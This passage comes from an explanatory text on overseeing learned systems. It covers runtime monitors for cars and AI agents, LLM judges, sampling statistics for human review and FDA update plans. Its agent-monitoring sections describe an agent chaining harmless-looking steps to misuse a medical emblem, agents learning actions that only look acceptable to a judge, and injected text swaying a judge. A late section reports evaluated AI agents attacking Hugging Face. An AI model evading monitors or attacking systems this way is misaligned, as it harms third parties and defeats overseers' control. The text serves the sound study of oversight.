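The second kind of certificate, for lane markings, shows that the idea is hard to extend. The monitor checks that the proposed lane lines are parallel, are the right distance apart, and match bright lines in the camera image. It caught several errors by a real driver-assistance program, but it also rejected correct lines when the paint was faded or other cars were in the way. Each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, too slow for 10 decisions a second. Chow and colleagues consider this certificate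 less trustworthy than the lidar one because a lane is a social convention and the evidence for it needs interpreting. Recognising a pedestrian would take far more interpretation, and nobody seems to know what a short, checkable proof that something is a person would contain.

### Asking someone at a distance

Stopping can keep a driverless car safe for a while, but the car can't stay in the road forever. Companies that run these cars therefore employ remote assistants, whom the car can contact when its software can't determine how to proceed. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven of these companies how their remote assistance works, and their answers are the best public account of it.

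Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Assistants answer questions that cars send them rather than watching the cars, and return to a pool between questions. Waymo's longer reply to Markey says that answers take seconds on average, and that in the vast majority of cases the car resolves the question before the assistant does. It also says that the service isn't designed to help avoid collisions in real time, which fits the evidence on human reaction times.

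What the assistant can do varies by company. The delays below come from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the investigation report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office. They are one-way transmission times and don't include the time the assistant needs to look at the scene and answer.

| Company | One-way delay | What a remote assistant can do |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | Answer questions, suggest a path |
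| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms | Approve or suggest a manoeuvre |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Give limited, structured input |
| Motional | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | Approve the car's plan or suggest another |
| Aurora | Not disclosed | Give information and advice |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Give advice and, as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph |

The seventh company, Zoox, gave a worst case of 333 milliseconds. An extra tenth of a second hardly matters for a car that has already stopped, although Markey's office treats these differences as a serious risk. The delay matters more when the car is still moving or a person is driving it remotely. Tesla limits the risk of remote driving by allowing direct control to begin only when the car is stationary.

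Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, requires that safety not depend on a person responding, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). If nobody answers, the truck would pull off the freeway, for example. Motional's reply describes a similar design, in which a car that loses its connection moves to a safe position or stays in one. Both companies are right to put the automatic fallback first, because it has to be safe on its own and it gives the person time to work out what to do next.

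All seven companies say that the car's own software makes the final decision and would reject dangerous advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites an NTSB investigation that gives a reason to doubt this. It found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. The office is openly critical of the industry, and one incident doesn't show how often this happens, but it points to a weakness in the design. The software can reject a path with a cyclist in it because it can detect the cyclist, but if it requests help because it can't tell whether a bus is loading children, it has no good way to check the answer. The assistant's answer is then in effect a label from one person, used in real time without the second opinion that a careful team would want for a test image.

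None of the seven companies would disclose how often its vehicles ask for help, and the rate can't be calculated from the published staffing and mileage figures. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week, which is about 340 miles of driving per hour for each of the 70 assistants on duty. If an average request took ten seconds, those assistants could handle about 25,000 an hour, or roughly one for every mile driven. The true rate is probably far lower, because cars would have to wait if the assistants were always busy.

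Remote assistance also depends on the car detecting that it needs help. Motional says that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent by 2026, because the cars had learned to handle them. Those figures cover only the problems the cars detected.

### Automated judges for AI agents

People soon tire of approving an AI agent's actions one by one, so developers have started to use automatic monitors for this too. As with cars, some monitors enforce rules that engineers can write down, and others rely on learned judgement.

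Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues built a monitor of mostly the first kind for agents in military planning, where many of the rules are already written down (*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, 2026). In one of their examples, an agent that arranges medical evacuations requests a protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, changes the cargo list so that the notes mention ammunition, and sends the aircraft across. Each step could be acceptable alone, so a monitor that checks one action at a time would allow all four, but together they misuse the medical emblem.

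One monitor keeps a record of earlier actions and checks three things: the locations of people, aircraft and data, the order of events, and the content of the text. It tries each action on a copy of the simulated world before allowing it, and blocks the action if the result would break a rule. In simulations of two military settings and one civil one, no attack succeeded and there were no false alarms. With only one or two of the checks, in any combination, a substantial share of attacks still succeeded. When the monitor blocked an action, the agent found an acceptable alternative about four times in five.

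These results are encouraging for rules about places and times, but they all come from simulations designed by the same team. The team reports that the protection fails if an agent has tools that the monitor doesn't cover, or if someone can forge the evidence. The check on text also differs from the other two. A monitor can calculate whether an aircraft has crossed a line, but to decide whether a note describes ammunition, it has to interpret wording that can vary endlessly.

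For many agents, nearly all the important rules are impossible to write as formulas. For example, a user may expect a programming agent not to delete anything valuable or do more than the user asked. Developers can instead use a second language model as a judge. It receives the proposed action, the user's instructions and some of the recent history, and returns a verdict, such as allow, block or ask the user. It can do this in seconds for every action, without the boredom that can affect human reviewers.

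But a judge of this kind is another learning system without a written specification, so developers have to validate it the same way as the detector. People label a sample of actions as acceptable or harmful, and testers compare the judge's verdicts with the labels. As with human approvals, overall agreement reveals little when harmful actions are rare, so testers need to measure separately the share of harmful actions the judge blocks and the share of acceptable actions it blocks. If five actions in 1,000 are harmful, a judge that blocks 80 per cent of harmful actions and 1 per cent of acceptable ones would stop four of the five harmful actions and also block about ten acceptable ones.

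The main difficulty in testing the judge is finding enough harmful examples. Showing that it misses no more than 10 per cent of harmful actions takes at least 29 of them, and the judge must catch them all. If five in every 1,000 actions are harmful, people would have to label about 5,800 actions from ordinary use to find that many. Testers can write harmful examples themselves, which takes much less work, but the result then applies only to the kinds of harm they thought of. The labels may also be uncertain, since two careful people can disagree about whether an agent went beyond its instructions.

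The judge may share the agent's blind spots, particularly if both are versions of the same model, so a harmful command that the agent mistakes for a harmless one may well get past the judge too. The risk grows if developers train the agent to get its actions approved by the judge, because training could then reward actions that only look acceptable, much as OpenAI's simulated robot hand learned to look as if it was holding an object. A file that the agent reads could also contain text written to influence the judge's decision, a problem that a lidar monitor doesn't have.

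Validation also goes out of date when either model changes. Kekatos and colleagues note that military users receive models as finished products, which suppliers update on their own schedule. A judge that worked well with the old agent may be less reliable with a new one that makes different mistakes. Developers can rerun the judge on the old labelled actions in minutes, but those actions came from the old agent, so people also have to label some of the new agent's actions.

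## Expert review after the decision has been taken

An automatic monitor in a car has to judge a frame within a tenth of a second, but a person can examine a recording of it a week later and take as long as necessary. By then the car has braked or driven on, though the person's label can still help estimate how often the detector fails on real streets. If it fails too often, the company can restrict where the car drives or retrain the detector.

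### From the log to a correction

Review works as a loop:

1. The car logs what the camera recorded and what the detector reported.
2. The company selects some of the logged decisions.
3. Experts label them, preferably without seeing the detector's answers.
4. An analyst compares the labels with those answers and estimates the current failure rate.
5. If the rate is too high, the company restricts or retrains the system, and the loop starts again.

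Experts can review only what the car logged. A raw colour frame at SMIRK's resolution takes up about 1.1 megabytes, so an hour of driving produces 39 gigabytes, and a company may keep only a fraction of it. The cars need to save some frames at random, as well as those with low confidence or from just before hard braking, or reviewers will never see the detector's confident misses. Each record should include the software version and the frame's probability of being selected, because analysts will need both.

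Few organisations seem to have a complete process for monitoring learning systems and correcting them after human review. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies of how developers monitor and audit learning systems in use. They found many tools for detecting changes in the data or keeping records, but few that connect these to human decisions and corrections. Their map of the studies has 30 entries under model monitoring and only one under data labelling. The studies were hard to select, and two of the researchers had low initial agreement when screening the full texts (kappa = 0.28). Nirujan and colleagues also warn that a model's performance can decline while ordinary measures such as processor and memory use look normal, so someone has to check the model's answers.

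### How many failures before a reviewer finds one

Suppose reviewers select a fraction s of all decisions at random. Each failure then has a probability s of reaching a reviewer, so on average 1/s failures occur up to and including the first one reviewed. With a failure rate of p and K decisions an hour, the average time this takes is

$$T=\frac{1}{s\,p\,K}$$

At 36,000 decisions an hour and a failure rate of 0.01 per cent, the detector fails 3.6 times an hour. Checking 0.1 per cent of decisions is light work, at 36 frames an hour, but reviewers will see their first failure only after an average of 1,000 failures, or about 278 hours. One time in 20, it will take at least 832 hours, or nearly 3,000 failures.

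The average number of failures before a reviewer sees one, here 1,000, depends only on s. A detector that failed 100 times as often would reach that number in less than three hours. At the original failure rate, a fleet of 1,000 cars would reach it after about 17 minutes of driving, and reviewing the fleet would take 379 people, as many as checking every frame from one car.

If the detector tends to miss a person for 50 frames in a row, 1,000 failures correspond to about 20 people in danger, not 1,000. Reviewers who check one frame in 1,000 have only a 5 per cent chance of seeing any of the 50 frames in which the detector missed a particular person.

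Finding one failure also doesn't show that the detector has got worse, since some failures are normal. If a car drives day and night, reviewers check 6,048 frames a week. Suppose the company investigates whenever they find three or more failures in a week. At the usual failure rate of 0.01 per cent, it would have a false alarm in about 2 per cent of weeks. If the rate rose to 0.1 per cent, the company would have a 94 per cent chance of detecting the change within a week, but the detector would have made about 6,000 errors by the end of that week.

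### Reviewing suspect decisions more often

A team can find failures faster by concentrating on decisions that look doubtful, but the raw results then don't give the overall failure rate. *Rapid Damage Assessment Using Social Media Images* (Imran, Qazi and colleagues, 2020) describes a system used during Hurricane Dorian in 2019. It collected about 280,000 images from Twitter and classified about 160,000 as relevant, and 26,000 of those as showing damage. Volunteers from an emergency response team received a batch to check every few hours. They checked about 29,000 images in all, and their answers on whether there was damage matched the system's classification for 76 per cent of them.

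Most batches contained all the images that the system had marked as damage but only some of the others, so the 76 per cent agreement doesn't measure the system's accuracy on all relevant images. Suppose the experts checked all 26,000 "damage" images and 3,000 of the other 134,000. If they agreed with 75 per cent of the first group and 85 per cent of the second, they would agree with 76 per cent of what they checked, and the system would be right on 83 per cent of all relevant images. If the shares were instead 80 and 41 per cent, they would still agree with 76 per cent of what they checked, but the system would be right on only 47 per cent of all relevant images. The interface also showed the experts the system's answer, which probably made them more likely to agree with it.

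The review was still useful for finding types of error. Imran and colleagues learned that the system had trouble with floods photographed from a distance and with dark or blurry scenes, and that it sometimes mistook piles of rubbish for damage. To get a failure rate as well, they would have had to give each checked image a weight that reflected its chance of selection. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024), in *DeepSample*, compare eight sampling methods for this purpose. One of the simplest uses the formula

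$$\hat p=\frac{1}{nN}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{z_i}{\pi_i}$$

N is the number of logged decisions, of which experts label n. For each labelled decision, z is 1 if the system failed and 0 if it didn't, and π is the probability of choosing that decision on any one draw. A failure that was unlikely to be chosen gets more weight because it represents more unchecked failures.

Take the million frames from the active-learning example, in which the detector was uncertain about 20,000 and wrong on 30 per cent of those, and wrong on 0.1 per cent of the other 980,000. Experts have time to label 2,000 frames. If they choose at random, they will find about 14 failures, and their estimate of the failure rate will have a standard error of 0.19 percentage points. If they label 1,000 frames from each group, they will find about 301 failures. Each uncertain failure then counts as 20 and each confident one as 980,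 so the estimate is

$$\frac{300\times20+1\times980}{1{,}000{,}000}\approx0.7\%$$

The standard error falls to 0.10 points, and the developers get 20 times as many failures to study. But the part of the estimate that covers confident mistakes depends on about one failure. The experts have a 37 per cent chance of finding none, in which case they will conclude that the detector makes no confident mistakes, when it has made 980.

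Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, tested DeepEST, a method that adapts its choice of cases as it goes. It picks the first case at random. Once it has picked a suspect case, it is more likely to pick other suspect cases, but it makes about one choice in five at random in case the signs of suspicion are misleading. The researchers tried it on sets of small images whose labels they already had, with a limit of 200 labels. For a classifier of handwritten digits that was right 99.05 per cent of the time, random sampling found an average of 1.9 failures, whereas the version of DeepEST that treated low confidence as suspect found 44.6.

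That version's estimate of the failure rate was slightly less precise than the estimate from random sampling. Another version, which also considered how far each picture was from the training data, found only 11.9 failures, but its estimate had about an eighth of the mean squared error of random sampling's. For a classifier that was right only 70 per cent of the time, every version of DeepEST gave a less precise estimate than random sampling, which already found about 57 failures. Guerriero and colleagues note that the method suits rare failures. A good pedestrian detector rarely fails, so the method would suit it, provided its confidence scores give some indication of where it fails.

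### Correcting an automatic checker

An automatic checker, such as a second network or an AI judge, can give a verdict on every logged decision. It will make mistakes, but experts can measure its bias on a small sample and subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, worked out how to do this with valid confidence intervals. For an average, such as a failure rate, the estimate is

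$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(\tilde X_i)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(X_i)-Y_i\bigr)$$

Here f is the checker's verdict, with 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and Y is the expert's verdict. The first term is the fraction of the N unlabelled decisions that the checker marks as failures. The second is the checker's average error on the n decisions that experts have labelled.

Suppose the checker flags 2 per cent of a million decisions as failures. Experts label another 2,000 decisions and find that the checker understates the failure rate by 0.5 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 per cent.

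The gain in precision depends on how often the checker and the experts disagree. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the 95 per cent confidence interval as

$$\hat\theta\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where the two variances describe how much the checker's errors and its verdicts vary. If the checker missed 16 failures among the 2,000 decisions and raised six false alarms, the interval is 2.5 per cent plus or minus 0.46 points. The experts' labels alone would give plus or minus 0.68 points, and the experts would have to label about 4,400 decisions to match the corrected estimate. A checker that disagreed with the experts on 5 per cent of decisions would do more harm than good, since the interval would widen to nearly a full point either way.

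*PPI++* (2023) deals with bad checkers by multiplying the checker's contribution by a factor λ. At λ = 1 the method is the original one, and at λ = 0 it uses only the experts' labels. The method estimates the best λ from the data, and the result is essentially never worse than either extreme. This estimate is unreliable when there are very few labels, so *Regression for the Mean* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) uses regression methods designed for small labelled samples. *Beyond Point Predictions* (2026) extends the approach by using the distribution that a model predicts, not only its single best guess.

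The method needs the labelled decisions to come from the same source as the rest, although Angelopoulos and colleagues also cover some kinds of distribution shift. It also needs a checker that has not learned from those labels. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a guide to the method, lists this independence as a condition for valid results. A checker trained on the same 2,000 labels would agree with them too often, so the correction would be too small.

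Very rare failures are harder to measure. If a detector fails on 0.01 per cent of frames, 2,000 labelled frames will usually contain no failures. If the checker agrees with the experts on all 2,000, the formula gives a correction of zero and an extremely narrow interval. But by the 3/p rule, 2,000 agreements only rule out a disagreement rate above about 0.15 per cent, which is 15 times the failure rate the team is trying to measure. Angelopoulos and colleagues also provide intervals that don't rely on large samples. These would avoid the false precision, but the team would still need more labels. Prediction-powered inference is therefore more useful for an AI assistant that fails on 2 per cent of tasks than for a good pedestrian detector.

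### When a decision hides its own outcome

Experts can label a logged frame whatever the car did, because the car's decision doesn't change whether somebody was in the road. In many other uses, the only way to find out whether a decision was right is to wait for the outcome, and the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

Suppose a hospital's program decides which of 1,000 patients should get a treatment. It approves 600, and 60 of them do not benefit. It refuses the other 400, and nobody can observe how they would have responded. An analyst who looked only at the treated patients would report an error rate of 10 per cent. The true rate over all 1,000 decisions could be anywhere between 6 per cent, if every refusal was right, and 46 per cent, if every refusal was wrong, and adding more patients would not narrow this range.

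Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in a 2017 paper on bail. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether that person would have returned for trial. The researchers' partial solution relies on some judges releasing more people than others. If a court assigns cases to judges roughly at random, analysts can start with the defendants released by the most lenient judge, because their outcomes are known. A program then hypothetically jails the riskiest of these until it has released the same share of defendants as a stricter judge. The analysts can then compare failures to return among the remaining defendants with those among the people the stricter judge released. This method gives no information about people whom every judge would have jailed.

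A more direct solution is to override a few refusals at random and observe what happens. Doctors could justify this only if they were uncertain whether the treatment would help. Experts can instead read the files of refused patients and say what they would have done, but they would be judging something that never happened, and they can make the same mistakes as the program. In breast screening, some of the missing outcomes become known later, as the interval cancers did in the MASAI trial.

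The problem is less severe for the pedestrian detector. If the car brakes hard for a man at the kerb, reviewers can confirm that he was there, but not whether he would have stepped out. They can therefore measure how well the detector finds people, but they have much less evidence on how often the car brakes unnecessarily.

### How evidence goes out of date

An estimate from last month's log describes the streets and software as they were that month. The operational profile changes when winter comes or the company enters a new city. The right answer can also change, for example if the company decides to count people on scooters as pedestrians.

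In *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2023) ran the whole loop on a small scale. In each of eight rounds, a network classified 1,000 new pictures of handwritten digits, and an automatic checker then estimated its accuracy. If the estimate fell too far, the program requested 500 labels and retrained the network. The researchers already had all the labels, so nobody had to do the labelling. From the fourth round, they labelled 2s as 7s and 7s as 2s.

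The network's accuracy fell from 86 to 70 per cent, but the first checker, which looked for inconsistencies inside the network, estimated it at 87 per cent. The pictures looked the same as before, so the network processed them normally and showed no sign of a problem. Over the remaining rounds, the estimate never dropped enough to trigger a request for labels. Guerriero, Lyu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Assessing operational accuracy of CNN-based image classifiers using an oracle surrogate* that checkers of this kind take their knowledge from the training data or the network itself, which becomes less useful when real inputs differ from the training data.

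A second checker also had rules from outside the network. The researchers assumed that people wrote the digits on three types of form, one of which accepted only 2 and 5 and another only 1, 4 and 7. After the swap, the network often reported a 7 on a form that accepted only 2 and 5, so the checker estimated an accuracy of 68 per cent and triggered a request for labels. After three rounds of labelling and retraining, accuracy reached 89 per cent. Outside knowledge helped here, but the rule happened to suit the change. It would not have detected a swap of 2 and 5, which belong on the same form.

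Reviewing a small random sample in every round would have been a simple safeguard. At 86 per cent accuracy, 100 random pictures contain about 14 errors, and at 70 per cent they contain about 30, a difference large enough to notice without an automatic checker. A checker can help a team decide where to look, but the team should also review pictures when the checker doesn't prompt it to.

Retraining fixed the digit reader but made the earlier measurements obsolete. After the first retraining, the network scored 83 per cent on its verification data, which still included old labels, but only 73 per cent on the new pictures. In the last two rounds, the verification score was instead too low, at 82 per cent compared with 89 per cent in use.

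Developers can test the new detector on old labelled frames held out of retraining. But the old detector's uncertainty influenced which frames the experts labelled, and the new detector may fail on other frames. Suppose it fixes every known failure but makes new errors on 0.05 per cent of the frames where the old one had high confidence. Even if experts had labelled 1,000 of those frames at random, there would be a 61 per cent chance that none of them contained a new error.

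Frequent updates leave little time to gather evidence on each version. At 36 reviews an hour, one car driving day and night provides 6,048 reviewed frames a week. If reviewers find no failures in that week, the company can claim a failure rate of at most 0.05 per cent. To claim 0.01 per cent, it would need five weeks with the same software. A larger fleet shortens this time only if the company also pays for more reviews.

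Restricting the system has an advantage here because it leaves the software unchanged. If a detector fails much more often at night, the company can immediately stop driving at night. The evidence from daytime driving still applies, and the developers can work on the night-time problem without exposing anyone to it.

### Planned updates to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new application for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since a law passed in December 2022, a manufacturer that expects to keep changing a device can instead ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with it. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

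According to the FDA's December 2024 guidance, a plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a mammography program might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan would specify where the new images will come from, how experts will label them, which separate images the manufacturer will use for testing, and how well the new version must perform. If a version falls short, the manufacturer must not release it. Using the program to look for a different disease would be outside the plan and need a new application.

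This is a sensible compromise because the FDA reviews the method of updating in advance, and each new version still has to pass its own test. The manufacturer also has to choose the pass mark before seeing the results, which makes it harder to excuse a disappointing score. However, the protection depends on the quality of the test. If the manufacturer keeps reusing the same test images, some versions may pass by luck, and the images may no longer resemble those of current patients. A plan also covers only changes that somebody anticipated. A hospital that unexpectedly starts screening a different population would need fresh labels even if the software stayed the same.

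### An incident that took 12 days to trace

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | The main part of the attack begins |
| 11–13 July | The attack reaches its peak |
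| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | An internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

OpenAI found out what its agents had done 12 days after the main attack began and a week after its peak ended. The victim had disclosed the attack four days earlier. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

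A lack of records does not seem to have caused the delay. OpenAI later gave about 1,300 agent transcripts to two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 700 agents had taken part. If each participant's transcript had had a one in 100 chance of being read by a person, there would have been a 99.9 per cent chance of someone reading at least one. Reviewers would still have had to read it promptly and recognise what it showed. Random review is well suited to finding an episode that involves hundreds of agents, though it can miss a single bad frame for weeks.

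On 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack peaked, METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis explaining it in detail. OpenAI says it has improved its monitoring and the isolation of its test systems. These changes may prevent or shorten another attack, but they came too late to help Hugging Face.

### How much harm review can limit

The delay after a reviewer receives a failure can matter more than the sampling rate. Let D be the number of hours that experts take to label it and the company takes to respond. The average number of failures before the company acts is

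$$H=\frac1s+p\,K\,D$$

These figures assume that the company acts on the first failure reviewers find. With a failure rate of 0.01 per cent and a delay of 72 hours, one car produces about 259 failures while the company labels and responds. Including the failures before reviewers find the first one, the total is about 1,259 if the company reviews 0.1 per cent of decisions, 359 if it reviews 1 per cent, and 260 if it reviews them all. Beyond a certain point, it is therefore better to spend money on faster labelling and response than on reviewing more decisions. For a fleet of 1,000 cars, the failures during the delay rise to about 259,000, which is a strong reason to restrict the cars first and investigate afterwards.

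Some decisions are also easier to repair than others. If a benefits office wrongly refuses a claim and a reviewer finds the error, the office can still pay the claimant later, with compensation. If a car fails to brake for a pedestrian, review can only help protect other pedestrians in future. Even if experts checked every decision and the company responded instantly, H would still be 1, because the first failure must happen before anyone can review it.
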